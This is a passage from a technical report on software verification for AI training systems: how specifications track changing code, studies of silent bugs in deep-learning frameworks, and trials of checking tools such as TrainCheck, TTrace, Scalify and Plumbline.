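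Most code changes, such as speeding up a data structure without altering the logged events, should not require changes to the specification. Engineers do have to extend it when they add a type of message or a new role. Once the specification matched the code, the team began to specify such changes before implementing them, as it did for a message that a retiring leader uses to nominate its successor.

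Howard and colleagues record 107 changes to the protocol specification during the trace-validation work, but they don't say how often the specification has needed changes since. The 16 weekly sets of changes cover all of CCF, and the protocol code is only 2,174 lines, or about 3 percent of it. Keeping a specification up to date could take much more work for a component that engineers rewrite every week.

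### Infer: general properties and no specification to maintain

Meta, formerly Facebook, took a different approach with Infer, a tool that examines source code without running it. Infer looks for mistakes that are wrong in almost any program, such as using a result that may not exist, leaking memory or letting two threads use the same data unsafely. *Continuous Reasoning* (O'Hearn, 2018) describes the general idea as formal reasoning that follows a codebase as it changes.

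Infer summarises what each function needs from its caller and what it may return or leave behind, then uses that summary wherever other code calls the function. In the encryption library OpenSSL, for example, one function could return no result because of a failure several calls further down, and its caller used the result without checking. A programmer reading only the caller would have had little reason to suspect this. The summaries also save time because Infer doesn't have to reanalyse the whole program after each change. At Facebook, it usually reported within about 15 minutes.

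Facebook first ran Infer overnight on its whole Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, but the developers acted on almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each code change during review. In slides for his keynote *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, O'Hearn says developers fixed about 0 percent of the issues reported overnight and about 70 percent of those reported at review, although the analysis was the same. Facebook put the review-time rate at around 80 percent when it open-sourced Infer in 2015.

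Developers explained that during a review they already had the code in mind, whereas an overnight report interrupted other work and might concern code somebody else had written. The comparison did not isolate the effect of timing, because the overnight run listed old problems in the whole codebase, while the reviews mostly showed problems that the change itself had introduced. People may be more willing to fix their own new mistakes, whenever they hear about them. Still, the gap between fix rates of 0 and 70 percent is so large that a laboratory would be unwise to put its check results in a nightly list.

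Infer also remained useful during a major code change. Facebook's engineers wanted to convert part of the Android app from one thread to many, which meant using hundreds of existing classes in a way their authors had not planned for. Infer's developers had been working on a tool to prove the absence of data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. That definition stayed the same while the app's architecture changed. Infer's developers gave up on proof and built a faster detector that might miss some races. In the year to March 2018, Facebook's developers fixed more than 2,500 races it reported.

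But Infer doesn't check whether a function does what it was meant to do. It computes its summaries from the code, so specification drift can't arise, but the summary of an incorrect function describes the incorrect behaviour. Infer wouldn't report a merge rule that deletes the wrong list element without misusing memory, the CCF leader that commits transactions too early, or an all-reduce that leaves out one machine's numbers. General analysis does catch some silent errors, such as data races that corrupt a result without a crash, but it misses those in which the program safely computes the wrong result.

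O'Hearn's largest lesson in *Formal Methods at Scale* is that formal methods should adapt to programmers as well as the reverse. Infer, for its part, does not require programmers to write specifications. Instead, a dedicated team maintains the analyser, and Facebook could spread that cost over tens of millions of lines of code.

### How closely should a specification follow the code?

| Case | Who maintains the specification | When engineers notice a mismatch | How closely it follows the code |
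|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB Server | Server engineers, separately from the code | During the abandoned experiment | Loosely, with whole procedures simplified |
| Realm Sync | The product team | When the generated tests run | Almost line by line |
| WiredTiger | MongoDB's researchers | When the generated tests run | Only in its calls and their results |
| CCF protocol | CCF's developers, with a formal-methods expert | In continuous integration | Step by step, at about half the length of the code |
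| Infer | Nobody, because Infer derives its summaries | During code review | Completely, including any mistakes of purpose |

Davis and colleagues blamed their failure on how much the specification differed from the code. Howard and colleagues think the MongoDB team could have handled more of those differences by letting the checker infer missing values and by combining steps. Both explanations are plausible, and CCF's engineers needed both these techniques and a much more detailed specification.

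ShardStore's tests compare only results, so a hash table can serve as the specification for a log-structured merge tree even though the two work very differently. Trace validation compares steps, so a code change that rearranges them can break the check even if every result stays correct. Realm Sync's tests also compared results, but nobody had a simpler description of the correct results than the merge rules.

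CCF has a specification of each kind. The one for clients does not describe how the machines reach agreement, so it could stay the same even if the team replaced the protocol completely. In four seconds, model checking this specification found a case in which a client's read might miss a recent write, because a leader that the group had already replaced handled the request. The team decided that this was acceptable and that the documentation should explain it better. Work on the detailed protocol specification uncovered all six serious bugs. Client-level tests might have caught some of their effects, such as a lost transaction, but only if a test happened to produce the rare sequence of failures that led to them.

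## How training software changes and how it fails

AI training software has a reputation for changing much faster than CCF, which gets about 16 sets of changes a week, but people rarely give a figure. Open-source repositories allow a rough estimate.

### Commits per week

Megatron-LM is NVIDIA's open-source framework for training large language models across many GPUs. Its reusable part, Megatron Core, contains the parallelism code. RepositoryStats' *NVIDIA / Megatron-LM* (2024) listed 5,319 commits, or recorded changes, on 21 November 2024, including 4,024 since the start of 2022. By about April 2026, NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* listed 8,603 in total.

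vLLM is a serving engine, the software that runs a finished model for its users. RepositoryStats' *vllm-project / vllm* gave 5,755 commits in about April 2025. A year later, the machine-generated page *vLLM — Project History* (2026) put the total at about 16,100.

By contrast, the GitHub page for one copy of NVIDIA's communication library, *NCCL*, lists 279 commits. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, dates the original repository to November 2015.

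| Software | Period | Commits per week, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (training) | March 2019 to December 2021 | 9 |
| | January 2022 to November 2024 | 27 |
| | November 2024 to about April 2026 | 46 |
| vLLM (serving) | February 2023 to about April 2025 | 50 |
| | about April 2025 to April 2026 | 190 |
| NCCL (communication) | about ten years from November 2015 | 0.5 |

A commit can correct a typo or add a new kind of parallelism, so these rates are a poor measure of how much code changed. They also depend on how a company publishes its work. For Megatron Core, NVIDIA had merged just 52 changes through GitHub's review system by November 2024, and it moved development to GitHub only in December 2025. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the move. NCCL's low rate probably exaggerates its stability, since one public commit can contain months of internal work.

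The size of the code base matters too. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 128,275 lines in Megatron-LM's main directory at version 0.15.0. Megatron-LM's 46 commits a week therefore come to about 0.36 per thousand lines, compared with 0.25 sets of changes per thousand lines for CCF. A set of changes can contain several commits, so the two projects may be changing at about the same speed relative to their size. If so, the number of changes alone is a weak reason to think that specifications can't keep up with training software. Where the changes fall matters more, but there seems to be no breakdown of Megatron-LM's changes by component.

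There also seems to be no public measurement of how fast code changes inside a frontier laboratory. Open-source projects may be a poor substitute, because they have outside users who complain when an interface changes. A laboratory can change a function and all the code that calls it at once, so its internal interfaces may be less stable than Megatron Core's. But it can also update the specification in the same commit, which NVIDIA can't do for tests that other companies wrote.

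### Changes to the interface

NVIDIA's *megatron-core 0.20.1* (2026) lists every release of Megatron Core. NVIDIA went from version 0.1.0 in May 2023 to 0.20.0 in October 2026, an average of one new version every nine or ten weeks. In 2026 the gaps ranged from seven to ten weeks. At the recent commit rate, a team that upgrades to every new version takes on more than 400 commits each time.

Most of these commits should not break the public interface, because NVIDIA checks for that automatically. NVIDIA's *API Backward Compatibility Checking* describes a program that compares each proposed change to Megatron Core with the latest release. The program rejects changes that remove a public function or one of its parameters, reorder the parameters or add a required one. Developers may add functions and optional parameters, and they can exempt a function by marking it internal or experimental. To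 retire a function, they mark it as deprecated, keep it for another version with warnings and remove it in the version after that. If these are ordinary releases, users get four or five months' notice.

This program checks a very weak specification, comparing how code calls each function but not what the function computes. NVIDIA's list of forbidden changes also doesn't include new default values. The changelog in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/Megatron-LM core_v0.18.0* lists a new default that changes how the framework divides the training state in a form of data parallelism where each GPU stores only part of that state. A script that doesn't specify this setting may use different amounts of memory and time after the upgrade, although the trained weights should be the same apart from rounding.

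Other defaults do affect results. In scikit-learn, a general machine learning library for Python, 79 percent of the breaking changes to default values affected training or evaluation, according to an analysis cited in *PCREQ* (2025). A specification of the intended result can detect such changes when a comparison of function signatures misses them.

Some interface changes are merely inconvenient for a tester. NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/Megatron-LM core_v0.14.0* records that NVIDIA moved the code for this form of data parallelism to a different module in version 0.14.0 of Megatron Core. A test would have needed only a new import line. Users of NVIDIA's training library AutoModel had more to do, and NVIDIA's *release notes* point them to a migration guide for a new command line, a new section in run configuration files and a new way of submitting jobs to a cluster. Any check that started its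 runs through the old command line would have needed similar work.

Interfaces seem more stable in the lower layers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes Release 2.6*, for a library of kernels, list several fixed bugs and no breaking changes. One bug involved stored 8-bit weights when validation ran between training steps. NCCL began with five collective operations, and NVIDIA's *NCCL* still lists them, along with sending and receiving between individual GPUs. Behind that interface, NVIDIA has added kernels that cut the delay for small messages by up to a factor of nine. These kernels usually accumulate totals in 32-bit arithmetic, so the all-reduce test described earlier could probably use a tighter tolerance.

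These examples don't show how often breaking changes occur. *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases* (2026) cites a 2026 review of 97 studies of breaking changes, which lists tools for machine learning and data science as an open gap.

A training job also depends on many separately released libraries, but a team can hold all of them fixed by packaging them in one image. AMD's *Megatron-LM training performance testing version history* (2026) lists a series of such images. Two consecutive ones, versions 25.11 and 26.1, contain the same development build of PyTorch, dated 12 November 2025. A team can therefore keep even software that changes every day fixed for the length of a run, and a specification written for one large run has to match only those fixed versions. The specification is worth reusing only if it still matches the software after later upgrades.

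### What goes wrong

*Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) classified 1,000 fixed bugs, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. In 243 of them, the software gave a wrong result without crashing. The fixes date from June 2018 to October 2021, so the study describes older versions of these frameworks.

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) reports a lower share, with 77 reproducible silent bugs among 1,168 issues in TensorFlow's repository, or about 7 percent. The difference probably comes from how the samples were selected. Chen and colleagues started from merged bug fixes, whereas the 2021 study started from issues, many of which are questions or duplicates, and counted only silent bugs that could be reproduced. Neither percentage measures the risk that a particular training run contains a silent error.

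*An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch* (2023) found that inconsistencies between interfaces caused a quarter of the bugs it examined, logic errors caused another quarter, and wrongly implemented algorithms caused 12 percent.

Frameworks for large language models have similar problems. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, examined 308 resolved bugs. Of these, 168 were in Microsoft's DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and only nine in Megatron-LM, so the study provides little evidence about Megatron-LM. Crashes were the most common symptom, followed by incorrect results. The most common causes included misuse of an interface, wrong implementations, wrong configurations and missing checks on inputs. In one Colossal-AI bug, a data loader kept returning the same prompts, and training continued on them.

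Developers fixed 48 percent of the bugs by changing no more than ten lines, but 6 percent stayed open for over a month and drew more than ten comments. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to symptoms that appear far from their causes and to the cost of reproducing a failure on many GPUs.

As software matures, users report fewer crashes relative to wrong results. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) compares user-reported failures across successive open models. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the share with incorrect behaviour rose from 14.0 to 29.4 percent, but the total number of reports fell by 68 percent, so reports of incorrect behaviour fell by about a third. For Alibaba's Qwen models, such reports roughly doubled, from about 51 of 245 to 99 of 247. People using released models meet different faults than the engineers who train them do, but these reports suggest that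 crash counts become a worse guide to correctness over time.

Even obvious failures take a lot of work to diagnose. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 428 training failures on one production platform, where engineers had to read logs by hand in 89.9 percent of cases. Failures that needed escalation took 34.7 hours on average to diagnose, and 41.9 percent took more than a day. The average leaves out failures that the first engineer solved, so a typical failure probably took less time.

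Wen and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of dependency bugs in deep learning software, which found that half of the bugs surfaced in a different library from the one that introduced them. In their own work at Amazon, 27 of 61 problems lay in a framework's dependencies. A library's own tests can miss such a bug because they don't exercise the behavior its callers rely on. An interface specification would help if it included the guarantee the caller needs. If two libraries each meet their own specification but were written with different assumptions about each other, only testing them together will find the problem.

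Megatron-LM has too many combinations of settings for NVIDIA to have tested them all. He et al. found that about one line in 134 of its code is a branch on a configuration setting, or roughly 950 branches in total. A given model on given hardware uses only a small part of them.

All these studies are biased toward faults that somebody noticed. People notice a crash straight away, but a silent error is recorded only if someone becomes suspicious, finds the cause and reports it. The true share of silent errors is therefore probably higher than the published figures, though nobody can say by how much.

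### Which specification would have caught the fault?

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent errors with known causes. User code and frameworks each caused 32 percent of them, mathematical operations and hardware 12 percent each, and compilers 8 percent. The collection leans toward public software, with 70 cases from GitHub, 16 from discussion forums and only two from reports by organisations that train large models.

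One of those reports concerns BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained in 2022. The training software combined parts of Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. Megatron's tensor parallelism splits most layers among several GPUs but keeps a full copy of the small normalisation layers on each GPU. These copies should stay identical. DeepSpeed's optimizer, which updates the weights, had a bug in gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. For the copied layers, it clipped the gradients on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly drifted apart while the loss looked normal.

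A specification could have been one sentence long: every GPU that holds a copy of a weight must have the same value for it. A check would look roughly like this:

```
at every checkpoint:
    for each weight that tensor parallelism copies:
        compare the values on all GPUs that hold a copy
        report any difference
```

The check can require the copies to match exactly, because GPUs that start with identical copies and apply identical updates should get identical results. It's also quick, since the normalisation layers contain less than 1 percent of the model's weights. An engineer could rewrite the entire optimizer without changing the check, but would have to update the list of copied weights after changing how the framework splits the model.

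The same question applies to other faults. Jiang and colleagues report most of those below, and Yu and colleagues report the repeated prompts. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Megatron-LM bug that caused the wrong word vectors.

| Fault | Property that would have exposed it | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer clipped gradients on only one GPU | All copies of a weight are equal | Which weights the framework copies |
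| A compiler reused outdated code, and the model stopped updating | Compiled and uncompiled programs produce the same updates | Only the intended result |
| Tensor parallelism selected the wrong word vectors | The split model matches the same model on one GPU, within rounding | The definition of the model |
| A data loader repeated the same prompts | Each prompt appears once per pass through the data | The definition of a pass |
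| A training loop did not clear old gradients | Each update uses only the batches since the last update | Only the intended result |
| A script created the optimizer before altering the model | The optimizer holds exactly the weights that the script means to train | The list of weights to train |
| A script resized images to 1,024 pixels instead of 224 | Images have the intended size | The settings of that experiment |
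| BLOOM's loss repeatedly exploded with a 16-bit number format | Probably none, since the format behaved as defined | Not applicable |

The table makes specification look easier than it is, because the right property is easier to write once the fault is known. Before BLOOM's training, someone would have had to think to compare the copied weights. Comparing a split model with the same model on one GPU takes less foresight, because it can expose many kinds of mistake. That test would probably have exposed BLOOM's fault if it had run the optimizer, triggered gradient clipping and compared the copies on every GPU.

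The table's last fault shows a limit of specifications. Hugging Face's engineers had made an unsuitable choice, and they reduced the problem by switching to bfloat16 and clipping gradients. Checking the software against its specification would not have led them to either change. Nor would it help with a poor choice of learning rate or loss function, which may be a more common problem than bugs for a research team.

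*Training with Confidence* also argues that writing such properties by hand is impractical, because new interfaces, models and algorithms appear too quickly and a usable rule has to match the details of the implementation. BLOOM's rule, for instance, applies only with tensor parallelism and only to weights that the framework has marked as copied. The objection is convincing for those details, but the rule that copies must agree is much older than the code and doesn't depend on it. A team could keep the rule and have the framework supply the list of weights, though the check would then miss a weight that the framework had put on the wrong list.

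### Can research code tolerate errors?

Much of a laboratory's code consists of scripts that each answer one question. Suppose a researcher trains a small model on eight GPUs for six hours to try a new loss function. If the result looks wrong, checking the code quickly and rerunning it takes far less effort than spending a day on a specification. If the idea fails, as most do, the researcher deletes the script, and any specification of it becomes useless.

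Neural networks also tolerate a lot of error. A model can keep learning with some of its gradients wrong, and Jiang, Zhou and colleagues note that users sometimes accept a degraded model because retraining would cost too much. Even correct software gives variable results. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which identical training runs with the same random seeds differed by up to 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. A bug with a smaller effect may make no practical difference. If a bug affects both sides of a comparison equally, the better method may still score higher.

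These are good reasons not to specify most experiment scripts. They are weaker when an error is silent, because a researcher who sees nothing odd has no reason to rerun the experiment. A second run also repeats any software bug, so it helps mainly with hardware faults and bad luck.

Random variation can also mislead the researcher. Improvements from new ideas are often smaller than 2.9 points, so a bug of that size can determine which idea the researcher keeps. The bug is more likely to hurt the new idea than the baseline, because the new idea comes with new code and many people have already used the baseline. The researcher then sees a slightly worse result and concludes that the idea doesn't work. Nobody is likely to investigate a negative result that looks plausible, and the laboratory may avoid the idea for years.

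A script may be short-lived, but a conclusion from a two-day experiment may determine the settings of a run that lasts for months. The software beneath the script also outlasts it. Frameworks, mathematical operations and compilers, which all serve many experiments, account for 52 percent of the 88 silent errors in the collection. A team can benefit from checks on those layers without specifying its scripts. Another 32 percent of the errors are in user code, where a few general properties, such as the two in the table about optimizers and gradients, could catch some mistakes without a specification for each experiment.

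### The cost in a long run

In a long training run, a silent error can waste more computing every hour until someone finds it. Watching the loss doesn't help much. When Megatron-LM used the wrong word vectors, the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3 percent from that of a correct run. Engineers could see the difference only because they had a correct run for comparison, which a laboratory training its largest model doesn't have.

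The fault in BLOOM's training went unnoticed for ten days. The run used 384 GPUs, so ten days amount to 92,160 GPU-hours, or 8.5 percent of the 1,082,990 that Yu and colleagues report for the whole run. The engineers noticed the drifting copies by chance while investigating another error. Otherwise, they might have discovered the problem when they merged the copies into a finished model. Merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine more days.

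The 92,160 GPU-hours are an upper estimate of the computing lost in those ten days, because the engineers repaired the model instead of starting again. The error's effect on BLOOM's quality is hard to estimate. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues recreated the bug in a small language model and merged the diverged copies. Validation loss was 1.14 percent higher than it should have been after 2,000 steps and 3.05 percent higher after 4,000. Both the model and the training runs were far smaller than in BLOOM's case, so the percentages may not apply to BLOOM, but the increase suggests that finding such an error early protects a model's quality as well as saving computing time.

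Errors can waste more money in larger runs. An estimate by He and colleagues puts the cost of a single frontier training run at tens of millions of dollars. If a silent error spoiled 8.5 percent of a $50 million run beyond repair, the loss would be about $4.25 million. Late discovery also wasted GPU time on ordinary research clusters. In a 2020 study of a Microsoft platform, cited by Wen and colleagues, failures during model evaluation made up 24 percent of 400 sampled failures but 81 percent of the GPU time used by the sample, because training had already finished.

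## Trials of correctness checks on training software

BLOOM's engineers would have lost far less than ten days if a tool had compared the copied weights from the start. Researchers have since built tools that make such comparisons and tried them on real training software. Each tool needs a specification, and Jiang, Zhou and colleagues doubt that engineers can write one by hand and keep it up to date. Most of the tools therefore derive theirs from sources such as example programs, a simpler run of the same model, the mathematics of the model or the files that developers publish with it. The source largely determines which changes to the code will leave the specification valid.

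### Rules inferred from example programs

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck, which infers rules from programs that are probably correct, such as PyTorch's official examples. It records the functions these programs call and the changes in their model weights, then searches the recordings for patterns, such as two values always being equal or one function always calling another.

Most regularities hold only in some circumstances. The weights that tensor parallelism splits, for example, shouldn't match across GPUs. TrainCheck has to work out when a rule applies, roughly like this:

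```
for every pair of weights in the recorded run:
    if their values match, count the pair as a passing example
    otherwise, count it as a failing example
find the conditions that all the passing examples share
keep the rule if no failing example meets all those conditions
```

The rule that exposes BLOOM's fault had 38 failing examples for every passing one in an example program for the software behind BLOOM. A method that kept only common patterns would have discarded the rule, but TrainCheck kept it because the matching weights all carried a label marking them as not split. TrainCheck needed a recording from only two GPUs, although BLOOM trained on 384.

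To test TrainCheck, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors. TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step after the fault took effect. The two it missed were a miscalculated step count that ended training early and a fault in saving checkpoints. Detectors that monitor the loss and similar signals caught only two of the 20, both in models that had stopped learning altogether. The team also tried TrainCheck on open bug reports with unknown causes, and it helped them diagnose six new errors, three of which the developers have fixed.

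TrainCheck's results depend on the choice of example programs. It detected 82 percent of the 18 errors on average when given two programs similar to the faulty one, and 76 percent when given five random tutorials. One error involved a mixture-of-experts model, in which each word passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and only one of the 15 available tutorials trained such a model. Relying on examples is a drawback for a research laboratory, whose newest ideas won't appear in any tutorial.

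Irrelevant examples also cause false alarms. When the rules came from five or six similar programs, the false-alarm rate on programs with no known bugs was below 2 percent. In one real investigation, the rules came from a single program for a different kind of model, and 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were irrelevant. Twenty-six of the irrelevant violations concerned a missing function that the model under investigation had no reason to use.

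Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2 percent, although training very small models took up to 1.6 times as long. Inferring the rules took up to 38 hours, but a team can do that in advance. About 3,000 rules were inferred from six example programs, so someone has to choose which to check.

The rule that copied weights must agree carried over from the example program to BLOOM. The rules about function calls didn't, because the example's optimizer clipped gradients as part of its update, whereas BLOOM's called a separate function to do it. When a framework's developers reorganise its functions, a team can infer the rules about function calls again from updated examples, which takes mostly computer time.

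Unlike Meta's Infer, which derives its rules from the code it checks, TrainCheck derives them from example programs, so a mistake in the checked code gets into the rules only if the examples contain it too.

TrainCheck can't follow code that PyTorch's compiler has optimised, or kernels written in lower-level languages. It also stores a short fingerprint of each tensor (an array of numbers) instead of the numbers themselves, so it can check whether two copies are identical, but not whether a result is slightly wrong. Finding numerical mistakes requires comparing results with correct numbers and allowing for rounding.

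### A simpler run of the same model

Jiang, Fu and colleagues built TTrace to find mistakes in how a framework splits a model among GPUs. The trusted reference is the same model on a single GPU, which requires no splitting. Both versions start with the same weights and data and run one training step. TTrace then reassembles the pieces from the parallel version, checks that none are missing or overlapping, and compares the outputs and gradients with the reference layer by layer.

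The two versions do their additions in different orders, so they rarely agree exactly, and the rounding errors build up from layer to layer. A fixed tolerance could be too tight for late layers and too loose for early ones. TTrace measures how much difference to expect:

```
run the reference on some inputs
run it again with the inputs changed by about one rounding error
for each layer:
    expected = difference between the two reference runs
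    actual = difference between the parallel run and the reference
    report the layer if actual is much larger than expected
```

The difference between tensors A and B is the relative error ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries.

This works only if small errors stay small as they pass through the model. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that they do in a newly initialised transformer, the architecture of most language models. The expected error in the outputs grows in proportion to the number of layers. The error in the gradients can grow by a constant factor per layer, but that factor is close to 1.

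In their measurements, rounding errors were about the size of a single bfloat16 rounding (roughly 0.4 percent). The two bugs they plotted caused errors about a hundred times larger, so the exact threshold hardly matters for these bugs. Other bugs may be harder to separate from rounding, such as the one in the normalisation kernel, which added a tiny constant instead of subtracting it.

An error in an early layer affects later layers, so TTrace may report errors in most of the model. To find the source, it can replace each layer's input with generated values that are the same in both versions, so that only a faulty layer gives a different output.

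TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the team reproduced from Megatron-LM and NVIDIA's kernel library TransformerEngine. The team then tried many combinations of parallelism settings on the latest releases and found three new bugs. NVIDIA confirmed all three and has fixed two. One of them resembled BLOOM's bug, since the software failed to synchronise normalisation weights between GPUs.

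TTrace took 54 seconds to find a bug that selected the wrong word vectors. The bug had taken more than six hours to show up in the loss. To use TTrace, an engineer adds fewer than ten lines to the training code and writes annotations that describe how the framework splits each weight and layer.

The annotations have to change when the framework splits the model differently. TTrace also matches layers by name, so renaming a layer in only one version breaks the comparison. A faster kernel or a reorganised optimizer should need no new annotations, because the single-GPU model still defines the right answer.

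The biggest limitation is memory, because the reference has to fit on one device. A laboratory would have to test a smaller version of a large model and could miss faults that appear only at full size. Jiang, Fu and colleagues suggest using the slower but larger memory of the main processor, or letting the reference use forms of parallelism that engineers have already tested.

### Proofs that two programs compute the same function

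Software can record a model's calculation as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the edges show where its result goes next. A parallel version of the model has a different graph, with extra nodes for communication between devices. In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025), Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues present Scalify, which tries to prove that the two graphs compute the same function. Scalify compares formulas instead of numbers, so it needs no tolerance for rounding errors.

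Suppose two chips share the work of multiplying a matrix X by a matrix W. One chip gets the left half of X and the top half of W, and the other gets the remaining halves. The product is

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂,

and each chip calculates only one of the two terms. Scalify has a rule that recognises this situation and labels each chip's result as partial. Under another rule, an all-reduce turns the partial results into the complete product. If a programmer forgets the all-reduce, the next operation receives a partial result where the original graph has a complete one. No rule then applies, so the proof stops and Scalify reports the line of code.

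To test Scalify, Zulkifli and colleagues rebuilt 19 known bugs from several frameworks, including eight missing or unnecessary all-reduces. Scalify found 17 of the bugs in under a minute each, and the other two arose outside the computation graph. Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's software for running models on its own AI chips. Checking Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, took 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory. The time grows with the number of layers, but not with the size of the tensors or the number of chips.

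The trials covered only graphs for running finished models. Zulkifli and colleagues say the method applies equally to training, but they haven't shown this. If Scalify fails to prove that two graphs are equal, the cause may be a missing rule rather than a bug.

Scalify's 25 rules and the code for the operations they cover take up about 6,500 lines, more than fourteen times the length of ShardStore's reference models. Many machine learning models share these operations, so the team can reuse the rules. Support for sequence parallelism, another way of dividing the work, took only two more rules and 30 lines. The team has not yet covered context parallelism or pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds different layers. Any newly invented way of splitting a model would also need new rules. A faster kernel needs no new rules, but only because Scalify doesn't check the code inside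 kernels.

TrainVerify, another tool from 2025, has the same purpose. According to Zulkifli and colleagues, who created a competing tool, it turns the calculation into logical formulas about individual tensor elements and gives them to an automatic solver. They say this can take days for Llama-3.1-405B and requires the software to record how every piece of a tensor relates to the original. Even if these criticisms are accurate, a few days of solving would be acceptable before a training run that lasts months, but not after every code change.

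*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes a harder comparison, between two separately written versions of a model, one from Hugging Face's Transformers library and the other from the serving engine vLLM. Their graphs can differ in almost every operation. For example, the two versions of GPT-2 store some weight matrices in different orientations and multiply by them with different functions. Writing rules by hand for all such differences would take too long.

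The tool Emerge creates rules as it needs them. It runs both versions on the same input and looks for intermediate results that match within a tolerance of 0.01. It then proposes a general rule that would explain the match. If the operations are simple enough, a solver proves the rule. Otherwise, Emerge tests it on random inputs, as in property-based testing. Emerge can reuse an accepted rule in later layers. The final result therefore relies on both proofs and tests, and a rule that has passed only random tests could still be wrong.

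Emerge took 11 to 350 seconds to establish that correct pairs of models were equivalent. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs, while TTrace detected 7. This is one of the few tests of TTrace by outsiders, but the testers had built Emerge, a rival tool, and TTrace was designed for parallel training, not for comparing libraries.

Emerge also found eight new problems, and the libraries' developers confirmed all of them. In one, some of the attention code in both Transformers and vLLM ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls how the model scales its attention weights. Comparing two faulty versions would have shown no difference, so a second implementation is not automatically a trustworthy reference. The advantage of comparing implementations is that engineers can rewrite either one without maintaining a list of rules, as long as both are still meant to compute the same model.

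### Plumbline: a separate reference for each part of a run

Amazon's Plumbline had the broadest of these trials. Wen and colleagues developed it for teams that train newly released open models further on their own data. In September and October 2026, they checked five models on three training frameworks: NVIDIA's AutoModel, Megatron-SWIFT and Miles. Four of the models ran on all three frameworks, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ran only on Miles, which makes 13 combinations.

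Plumbline checks each part of a run separately, and the code under test never produces the reference.

| Part of the run | Trusted reference | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions | The versions that the framework declares | Exact match |
| Communication | The defined result of each operation, as for all-reduce | Exact match on every GPU |
| Training data | Text prepared with the model's official template | Exact match on every row |
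| Building and loading the model | The official settings and weights | Exact match |
| Saving and resuming | The training state at the moment of saving | Identical bits |
| Export and serving | The original weights, run on the same serving engine | Identical weights and the same server behaviour |
| Optimizer step | A recalculation in higher precision | Exact match or agreement within rounding |
| Gradients of one training step | The model's own published implementation | Error of at most four times the measured noise |
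| Whole run | The published training recipe | The run follows the recipe and stays stable |

Before loading a model, Plumbline fills every weight with NaN ("not a number"), so any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. To test the export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero. This should leave the weights unchanged, so the exported model has to match the original exactly.

Wen and colleagues also guard against checks that can't fail. If a rounding tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline adds that fault to a copy of the data and passes the check only if the check catches it. This would not help with faults nobody thought to add. A check that can't complete its comparison counts as inconclusive, not as a pass.

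### The step check

Because of rounding, Plumbline can't require gradients to match exactly. To check them, it takes enough of the released model's first layers to include every type of layer, then trains them for one step in the framework, changing one setting at a time. The reference is the model's published code, usually from Hugging Face, which runs in 32-bit precision on a CPU and processes each document separately. The reference therefore shares no kernels, parallelism or packing with the framework.

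For each group of layers, such as attention, the check calculates

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where g is the gradient from the framework and g_ref is the gradient from the reference. It then compares s with two measurements of ordinary noise. F₁ is the relative difference between two runs of the unmodified training recipe, and F₂ is the relative difference between the reference's 16-bit and 32-bit runs. The group fails if

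s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂).

Suppose, for illustration, that F₁ is 0.2 percent and F₂ is 1 percent, which makes the limit 4 percent. Wen and colleagues describe a real fault in which some normalisation weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their correct gradient when the model was split among eight GPUs, because the software had added up the same gradient twice. For those weights alone, s would be 7, or 700 percent, but the group also contains other weights. If the faulty weights contributed 1 percent of the group's gradient norm, s would be about 7 percent and the group would fail. At 0.5 percent, s would be about 3.5 percent and the group would pass. A large error in a small part of a group can therefore go unnoticed, so the choice of groups matters as well as the factor of four.

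Wen and colleagues chose the limit of four from results for three models on three frameworks. Where they knew of no defect, the unmodified recipe's error was at most 3.44 times the larger noise measurement. Where a step had a known defect and failed the check, the error was at least 4.35 times the noise. The gap between these figures is narrow, especially compared with the hundredfold gap in TTrace's two examples.

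Both numbers are also weaker evidence than they seem. The 3.44 covers only the unmodified recipe, and a correct run with other settings might produce larger errors. The 4.35 covers only defects that the check caught, whose errors had to exceed 4 by definition, so it doesn't show how many defects caused smaller errors and passed. Wen and colleagues could measure this by adding faults of different sizes to correct gradients, as they do for the optimizer check, but they don't report doing so.

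The limit at least stays fixed within each version of Plumbline, so nobody can loosen it to make a particular run pass. This safeguard is useful because Shi found that kernel libraries often loosen their tolerances. A team could avoid tolerances by requiring bit-for-bit agreement with a trusted framework, as He and colleagues did for ForgeTrain, but then the new code must also reproduce the framework's rounding.

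### Sixty-one problems

Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
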